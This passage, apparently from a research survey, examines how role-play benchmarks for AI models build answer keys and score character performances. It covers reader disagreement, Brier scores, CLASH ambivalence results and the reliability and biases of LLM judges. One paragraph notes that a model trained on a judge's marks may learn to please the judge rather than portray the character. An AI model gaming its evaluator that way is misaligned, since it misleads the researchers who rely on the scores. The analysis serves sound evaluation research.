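Another remedy is to drop ambiguous questions. Ahn and colleagues include some questions with false premises, but none about whether the character attended an event that never happened, because they consider the right answer ambiguous. If an interviewer asks Hermione whether she was there when Harry swam to Hogwarts, "No" is true, but it seems to imply that he swam. Without such questions, though, the benchmark can't catch a model that invents a memory of watching him from the shore.

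For LifeChoice, Xu and colleagues kept only books told in chronological order, excluding any with flashbacks or complicated timelines. They describe this as a precaution against leakage, and it does help, because a flashback can reveal a decision before the page where it occurs. But it also excludes books like *Wuthering Heights*, in which an opinionated housekeeper tells a lodger about events from many years before. The rule still allows first-person narrators, so it doesn't remove every unreliable narrator, but it probably removes many of the most interesting ones.

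Dropping items that canon doesn't settle makes the remaining answer key more trustworthy, which is often reason enough to do it for recall questions. For dilemmas, it removes the cases where a good reader would be unsure, so the test can't measure whether the model is unsure too. A benchmark that drops items should at least report how many and why.

### Voting on an interpretation

Researchers can keep a contested reading if most readers accept it. In *ARCANE*, Song and colleagues included an account of how a character changes if at least two of three readers accepted it. Of the 205 accounts that passed, 58 did so despite one reader's objection, and the test gives their reference answers the same weight as the others.

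Three readers are too few to identify the majority view reliably. If a share *q* of all informed readers would accept an account, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen readers accept it is

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

An account that 70% of readers would accept passes 78% of the time, while one that 30% would accept still passes 22% of the time.

The readers also judged each account separately, so a reader could accept both that Harry moves towards forgiveness in Book 5 and that he becomes angrier and more vengeful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the account they score against is "not the only defensible reading". They have some of the material for an answer key that accepts more than one reading, because they gave readers a space to propose alternatives and they label each reference answer as either typical of the character or plausible but less typical.

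### Relying on fans

Fans have already argued about many of these questions, and some benchmarks use their conclusions. Ngokpol and colleagues relied on wikis and a personality-voting site for their hero profiles, and Ahn and colleagues took character personality descriptions from Fandom.

Wikis are a good source for plain facts because many people check them and they often cite the chapter or episode. They are less suitable for interpretation. Editors who disagree about a character still have to produce one article, which may show no trace of the dispute. The article also tends to describe the character's whole life, which blurs how the character changes.

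Votes have a similar weakness. If 55% of voters choose one personality type and 45% another, the answer key records the winner just as it would if everybody had chosen it. Voters may also have different versions of a character in mind, such as the Thor of the films and the Thor of the comics. Models learn from these sites too, so a model that agrees with a key taken from a wiki may be repeating the wiki's interpretation, which tells us little about how well it understands the character.

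### Keeping the disagreement in the answer key

All of these remedies give each question one correct answer. The alternative is to record how many readers chose each option. Researchers who work with labelled data call disagreement "human label variation" when it reflects real differences in how people understand an item rather than mistakes.

Suppose ten informed readers answer the question about Nora's sick child. Seven say she would go home and three say she would stay away. One model gives a 70% probability to her going home, and another gives 100%. Both give the majority's answer the higher probability, so they are equally accurate, but the second model's probability doesn't reflect the readers' disagreement.

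The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, separates the two. It is the squared difference between the probability that the model gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here the "event" is that a reader picked at random says Nora would go home. The expected scores are:

- **70% model:** 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
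- **100% model:** 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.30 = 0.30

More generally, if a share *q* of readers choose an option and the model gives it probability *p*, then

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term comes from disagreement among the readers, and no model can reduce it. The second term measures how far the model is from the readers. It is 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second model.

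A model that gave only 40% to her going home would also score 0.30, because 0.4 is as far from 0.7 as 1 is. But that model favours the minority's answer, so it makes sense to report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

A model playing Nora would break character if it said she had a 70% chance of going home. Researchers can instead run the same scene a hundred times and count how often she goes. They should also check that each run makes sense by itself. A model that plays a devoted mother in one sentence and a woman determined to stay away in the next hasn't captured the readers' disagreement, even if its final choices split 70 to 30.

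With only ten readers, a 7–3 split is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 35% to 93% for the answer seven of them chose, so a test should use more readers, or average over many questions and avoid conclusions about any single one. It also has to separate disagreement from error, for example by asking readers which passages support their answers, showing them each other's evidence and letting them answer again. If three readers change their minds after somebody mentions the forgery, the question was less open than it seemed. The answer key should keep both answers if readers still disagree after reading the same passages.

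The choice of readers also matters, because answers may split differently among people who know only a film adaptation than among people who have read the play.

### Divided readers and divided characters

Disagreement among readers about a character is different from the character's own indecision. Every reader of *Les Misérables* can see that Jean Valjean is torn before the trial. Nora in *A Doll's House* is sure of herself when she leaves, but readers may still disagree about what she would do a month later.

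*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice when a character is torn. It criticises some earlier research for confusing ambivalence with disagreement between annotators. The benchmark has 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people. In one, a doctor must choose between two patients who need a kidney. Each dilemma comes with 11 short character descriptions, which GPT-4o drafted and people revised. The characters don't come from fiction, and all are called "Character A".

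The model has to say whether the character would find a certain action acceptable, and it can answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". If the character gives equal weight to the reasons on both sides, the correct answer is "Ambiguous". If the character sees both sides but cares more about one, the correct answer is "Yes" or "No". In a third type of description, the character used to favour one side but now values both equally, so "Ambiguous" is correct for the character's current view. Here is the accuracy of six of the 14 models, in percent:

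| Model | Torn from the start | Leaning to one side | Torn after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 123B | 62.9 | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0 | 95.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 92.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 | 95.4 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5 | 97.0 | 37.4 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 scored below the 33% expected from guessing on characters who were torn from the start. The models usually picked a side. In some cases, a model expressed more doubt in its reasoning than in its answer. When Qwen3-32B considered whether a character would take money from a customer's account without consent to save a colleague's job, it wrote that the character might see this as a necessary evil, and then answered "No".

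Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle to understand ambivalence, but one of GPT-5's scores makes this less certain. GPT-5 recognised a torn character 60% of the time when the description explained how the character had come to value both sides, compared with 24% when it only presented both values. This suggests that GPT-5 can often recognise ambivalence but needs a stronger cue. All 14 models tested have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better.

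People found the task much easier. Three students who didn't know the intended answers labelled the dataset, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.985 out of 1. "Ambiguous" in *CLASH* is therefore a single correct answer on which readers agree, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would match a 7–3 split between readers.

The answer key used by Lee and colleagues also can't be applied directly to questions about what a character does. They ask whether an action would be acceptable, and a person can remain undecided about that indefinitely. But however torn Valjean is, he has to be either in the courtroom or somewhere else when the judge passes sentence. An answer key for his choice would need separate entries for how strongly he feels the conflict and for how readers divide over what he does.

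## How are open-ended answers scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

When a model picks "Tell the court the truth" in the LifeChoice question about Jean Valjean, it may have understood him or may have picked what any hero would do, and its answer is C in both cases. Multiple choice also prevents a model from giving a decision that isn't listed, such as having Valjean go to the prosecutor in private the night before. A model that would have refused to play the scene, or dropped the role halfway through, may still pick a letter when given four options.

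A free-text answer can reveal all of this, but somebody has to read it. In *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people scored scenes from novels re-enacted by seven models, and took about 15 minutes to score all seven versions of a scene. The full test has 200 scenes, so one reader would need about 50 hours to score these models, and more time for any new ones. Most researchers therefore use a formula or an LLM judge.

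### One answer, four methods

In a made-up example, the reference answer for Valjean is "I will tell the court that I am Jean Valjean, because an innocent man must not suffer in my place." A model playing him replies, "I will tell the court that I am Jean Valjean, because the whole town will admire me for it." This reply makes the right choice for the wrong motive, since Hugo's Valjean expects to lose the town's respect along with his freedom. A second model replies, "Release him. I am the convict you want, and I cannot let him take my punishment." This reply matches the reference answer in both choice and motive, though the wording differs.

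Word overlap is the cheapest method. In a common version of Rouge-L, the measure used in *RoleLLM*, *L* is the length of the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the texts. Then

score = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

The vain reply has 19 words and the reference has 20. They share the first 11, so the score is 22/39, or 0.56. The faithful reply has 16 words and shares only four with the reference in the same order, so its score is 8/36, or 0.22.

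Entailment scoring compares meanings. A reply gets 100 if the reference implies it, 50 if the reference leaves it open, and 0 if the reference contradicts it. The score therefore depends on what the reference contains. If it says only that Valjean tells the court who he is, both replies get 100. If it includes his reason, the faithful reply still gets 100, but the vain one gets 50 or 0. It could get 50 because a man can want both to save an innocent person and to be admired for it.

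A judge using a rubric gives one number. Ahn and colleagues' personality scale runs from 1, for a reply that barely reflects the character, to 7, for an exact match. A judge might give the vain reply a 2 because Valjean isn't vain, or a 5 because he is giving up his freedom to tell the truth. Both scores are defensible, and we can't tell from the number alone which consideration the judge had in mind.

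Like Moral RolePlay, *CoSER* has the judge list faults instead. It was designed for whole scenes, in which the model under test plays every character in turn. GPT-4o compares the result with the conversation in the book and looks for faults under four headings: whether the characters react as they do in the book (storyline consistency), whether they seem human (anthropomorphism), whether they fit their profiles (character fidelity), and whether the conversation flows and makes sense (storyline quality). Each fault gets a severity from 1 to 5. If *V* is the total severity under one heading and *N* the number of turns, the score for that heading is

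score = 100 − 5*V* + 1.5*N*

with limits at 0 and 100. Suppose the judge gives Valjean's vanity a severity of 4 under character fidelity and 3 under storyline consistency. With a single turn, those headings score 81.5 and 86.5, the other two stay at 100, and the average is 92.

| Method | Right choice, wrong motive | Right choice and motive, different words |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.22 |
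| Entailment, reference gives only the action | 100 | 100 |
| Entailment, reference includes the motive | 50 or 0 | 100 |
| Rubric (1 to 7) | 2 to 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Deductions for faults (0 to 100) | 92 | 100 |

Word overlap gives the wrong reply the higher score, and entailment doesn't distinguish the two replies unless the reference answer includes the motive. Deducting points ranks them correctly, but a score of 92 makes a serious misreading look trivial. In a full scene, a model that played Valjean as vain would probably lose more points as the dialogue continued.

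Deductions are useful because a reader can check them. Sun and colleagues print an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which GPT-4o plays Mr Bennet teasing his daughter Elizabeth about her rumoured engagement. The scene scores only 34.5 for character fidelity, partly because the judge marks Mr Bennet down for being warm and supportive instead of sardonic. The judge also gives his lack of sarcasm a severity of 4 under anthropomorphism, and the reduced tension a 3 under storyline consistency, so one misreading of Mr Bennet lowers three of the four scores. However, the paper prints only some of the faults. The four scores are consistent with a 13-turn conversation and a total severity of 17 under character fidelity, of which the printed fault accounts for 4.

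### What a judge needs to know

Ahn and colleagues tested how much a judge benefits from having the relevant facts. They labelled 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand, marking whether each one fitted what the character could know. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then judged the same replies with and without the relevant rule (for example, that first-year Harry must not know about the flight to Hogwarts). Both judges matched the human labels more often with the rule.

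This makes sense, because with the rule the judge doesn't have to recall the plot of *Harry Potter* and work out what Harry knows. A judge who is told that Valjean expects disgrace only has to notice that the reply contradicts this. But a wrong rule would lead the judge to mark down good replies, and the errors in LifeChoice's version of the Valjean plot suggest that wrong rules aren't rare.

Ahn and colleagues also scored the replies with AlignScore, a much smaller model that measures factual consistency. They report that its results agreed with the GPT-4 judge's, and both did show that checking time and presence before answering helps a lot. But the results differed for retrieval alone, which raised GPT-4o's score from the judge by five points and lowered its AlignScore from 26.8 to 24.3. A small improvement on one measure may therefore not be an improvement on another.

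*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges have the more basic ability to tell who is speaking. The judge reads two lines of dialogue and profiles of four or five people, then identifies who spoke the second line. The dialogue comes from English novels, Chinese scripts, and videos in which experts explain a subject to people ranging from children to fellow experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8% right, and most models got between 40% and 60%. Twenty human judges averaged 90.8%.

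The human and model figures come from different sets of questions. The researchers kept 28,565 of more than 110,000 exchanges, choosing those on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker no more than 50% confidence. The models would have done better on ordinary dialogue. The people answered only questions that DeepSeek R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues think this made the task harder for the people, but it may have made it easier, because R1 would probably have been less confident about ambiguous exchanges and the human sample may therefore contain few of them. People are probably better than these models at recognising speakers, but the gap could be larger or smaller than 22 points.

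A low score on *PersonaEval* suggests that a judge may have a crude idea of how a character talks, but it doesn't prove that the judge's marks are wrong, because benchmarks usually tell the judge which character is speaking. In one exchange, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him and says what he suspects about Malfoy. The other speaker tells Harry that he is getting a bit obsessed. Ron says this line in the novel, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. A judge with this idea of Ron might give a low mark to a reply that matches how he talks in the books.

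Two ByteDance models trained to play characters were worse at recognising them than the general models they were based on. Models trained to reason did better than most, so newer judges may well be better.

### Do judges and people prefer the same answers?

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, had five people choose the better conversation in each of 200 pairs of role-played conversations, and treated the majority's choice as the right answer. When all five agreed, DeepSeek R1 made the same choice 73.9% of the time. R1 and the two other judges matched the majority less often when the people were more divided.

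That decline is unsurprising. When five people split three to two, only 60% of them agree with the majority, and we can't expect much more of a judge. But disagreement among people can't explain why R1 got about a quarter of the unanimous pairs wrong.

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement. GPT-5.1 rated replies to 200 questions on a five-point scale. The characters were invented personas, not characters from fiction. GPT-5.1's ratings correlated almost as strongly with those of two human annotators (0.82 and 0.84) as the annotators' ratings did with each other (0.88).

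A correlation of 0.83 sounds far better than an accuracy of 74%, but the two are on different scales. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, the probability that the judge and the person put two randomly chosen replies in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For *r* = 0.83 this is about 81%, and for *r* = 0.88 it is about 84%. So even the two annotators would have disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in six.

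Some of the remaining difference may arise because correlation rises when the replies vary more in quality. If half are good and half are nonsense, a judge that can recognise nonsense will agree well with people, even if it can't rank the good ones. The judges also differed, since GPT-5.1 is a later model than R1. The prompt contains everything a judge needs about an invented persona, whereas judging Ron requires knowledge of the novels.

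These results are compatible. A judge that can check a reply against a fact it has been given, and rate clearly different replies about as a person would, can still choose wrongly between two decent performances or fail to recognise a character from one line.

Two judges' scores can also correlate highly when the judges give different marks. If one judge gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although they never agree. Something similar may have happened in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), where three LLM judges scored role-play. Their scores correlated highly, but Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.47.

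Average scores can also hide disagreement between judges. Zhang and colleagues report more than 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they calculated it from the judges' average scores. If one judge gives two replies 5 and 3 and the other gives them 3 and 5, both average 4, so this method gives 100% agreement. The comparison does show that the two judges rank the systems in the same order, which matters because GPT-5.1 also supplied the rewards for training the winning system.

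LLM judges do best on narrow questions. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the researchers marked 50 items for each type of judgment and agreed with the judge 98% of the time on whether a model had refused a request (kappa 0.96). For the quality of replies to role-specific instructions, kappa was 0.44. For general instructions it was 0.12, partly because several replies were often equally good. Entailment is also a fairly narrow question. Peng and colleagues checked 200 verdicts of each type by hand and agreed with 90.5% of the "implied" verdicts, 92% of the neutral ones and 88.5% of the contradictions. But this only shows that the judge can compare a reply with the reference answer, not that the reference is the only faithful answer.

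### Length, polish and family

Longer replies can gain or lose marks, depending on the method. *CoSER* adds 1.5 points per turn to offset the extra faults in a long conversation, much like Moral RolePlay's bonus for speaking. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with people about which of two models was better 68.6% of the time with this correction and 64.5% without it. Ye and colleagues used an LLM judge's marks as rewards in training, and penalised very long replies so that the model couldn't raise its score simply by writing more.

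*CoSER* also offers some evidence on whether judges favour polished writing and models from their own family. The human marks in this table come from 60 scenes, and the other two columns from all 200. BLEU is another measure of word overlap with the original dialogue.

| Model | People (1–10) | GPT-4o as judge (0–100) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER 70B | 6.78 | 59.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.20 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
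| GPT-4o | 4.97 | 60.0 | 5.9 |
| CoSER 8B | 4.57 | 56.5 | 9.4 |
| Abab7 | 4.53 | 54.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 53.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.12 | 54.2 | 4.6 |

People ranked GPT-4o third, but GPT-4o ranked itself first when it was the judge. It also moved GPT-3.5 up from last place to sixth. Wang and colleagues think that the judge probably favours its own family. The rankings fit that explanation, but a total rise of three places across two models is weak evidence. If family were the main problem, a judge unrelated to any of the seven models should have done better. DeepSeek V3 was such a judge, and it agreed with people only 65.1% of the time, less than GPT-4o did. DeepSeek R1 reached 77.5%, so reasoning ability may matter more than the judge's family. A better test, which *Beyond One World* also lacks, would have judges from several companies score the same replies to see whether each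 favours its own company's models.

GPT-4o scored higher overall than CoSER 70B only because of storyline quality, which measures how smooth and logical the conversation is. GPT-4o scored 80.3 on storyline quality and CoSER 70B scored 75.5, but CoSER 70B was slightly ahead on the average of the other three headings. People strongly preferred CoSER 70B, so the overall score seems to give smoothness and logic more weight than they did. This may be due as much to the formula, which counts the four headings equally, as to the judge.

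Word overlap agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did, at 75.3% for BLEU and 72.0% for Rouge-L. This is surprising, because in the Valjean example the vain reply scored higher on word overlap. The likely explanation is that the CoSER models learned from dialogue in novels and so write more like novelists. That similarity raises their BLEU scores, and people liked the result in the larger model. Word overlap can therefore help to rank models even though it is no use for judging a single reply. But it also misranks CoSER 8B, which scores well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BLEU although people preferred Claude by a wide margin.

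Training a model on a judge's marks may also teach it what the judge scores highly instead of how to play the character. The model that Ye and colleagues trained this way beat its rivals by more when an LLM judge compared them than when people did. They attribute the human results partly to disagreement among the three students who compared the conversations (kappa 0.473). Random disagreement would move the results towards a tie, but a model that had learned what judges score highly would produce the same difference.

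Some researchers use a panel of judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks but can't remove a preference that all of them share. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three models from different companies. When their scores differ too much, GPT-4o mini makes the final decision, so the most contested replies depend on a small and rather old model.

Changing the judge can also change the scores. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) still uses GPT-4o as the judge for the *CoSER* test, whereas Gao and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Luna and don't compare their scores with the original ones. A reader who put the two sets of results in one table could conclude that a model was worse when its judge was only stricter.

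### Why the choice and the reason need separate marks

In a third reply, Valjean stays silent because so many people in the town depend on him. This reason does tempt him in the novel, but he doesn't act on it. If the choice and the motive are worth 50 points each, this reply and the vain one both get 50, although the vain reply is wrong about what Valjean cares about and this one is wrong about which concern decides his choice.

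A wrong motive behind a right choice can predict wrong choices in other dilemmas. A Valjean who wants admiration will confess in front of a crowd, but he has no reason to confess if nobody will ever find out who saved the innocent man. A tester could ask what he would do in that second case as a follow-up question. In *ARCANE*, Song and colleagues already score action and reasoning separately, along with how well the two fit together.

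*CoSER* asks models to write the characters' private thoughts but removes them before the judge reads the scene. That is reasonable for a test of conversation, since the other characters can't see those thoughts either. In a moral dilemma, though, it could hide that a character is acting from the wrong motive. If Valjean made a noble speech in court while thinking only about the town's admiration, the judge would see nothing wrong.

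A model may choose first and then write a reason that sounds right, so a stated reason isn't good evidence of how the model arrived at the choice. A judge can still score the reason as part of the performance. Characters may also keep their motives to themselves. Valjean might tell the court who he is without explaining why, and this could be more faithful than a speech about justice. A judge should therefore record a missing reason as missing rather than mark it wrong.

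### How to check a judge

Before relying on an LLM judge, researchers should compare it with people on a random sample of replies from their own benchmark. At a minimum, they should report:

- **How well people agree with one another.** At least two people who know the source have to mark the same replies. In the human check of *CoSER*, three annotators marked 20 different scenes each, so nobody can tell how often two of them would have agreed.
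- **How well the judge agrees with each person, by the same measure.** This needs a margin of error. With 200 replies, an accuracy of 74% could be off by about six points either way.
- **Separate results for the choice, the reason and refusals.** *EvolvingWorld* (2026) compares its judge with people on individual dimensions as well as on the average, where agreement was especially high. A benchmark that reported only the average could miss a dimension on which the judge does badly.
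- **Results for difficult cases.** These include villains, very long replies and pairs of similar quality.
- **The judge's exact version and instructions, and what happens when they change.** The researchers should also swap the order of the answers in a comparison and try a judge from another company.

Running the same judge twice is useful but not enough, because it can make the same mistake both times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows this for two locally run judges. Nine people rated the same 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, so disagreement among the people is unlikely to be the main reason the judges differed from them.

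How much agreement is enough depends on the size of the difference the benchmark is meant to detect. Suppose one model gives the better reply in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks the better reply 74% of the time, with random errors. The judge will then prefer the better model in 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.26, or about 55%, of pairs. Distinguishing that from a coin toss at the conventional 5% level would take more than 400 pairs. More pairs won't help if the errors are systematic, as they would be with a judge that marks villains down for cruelty.
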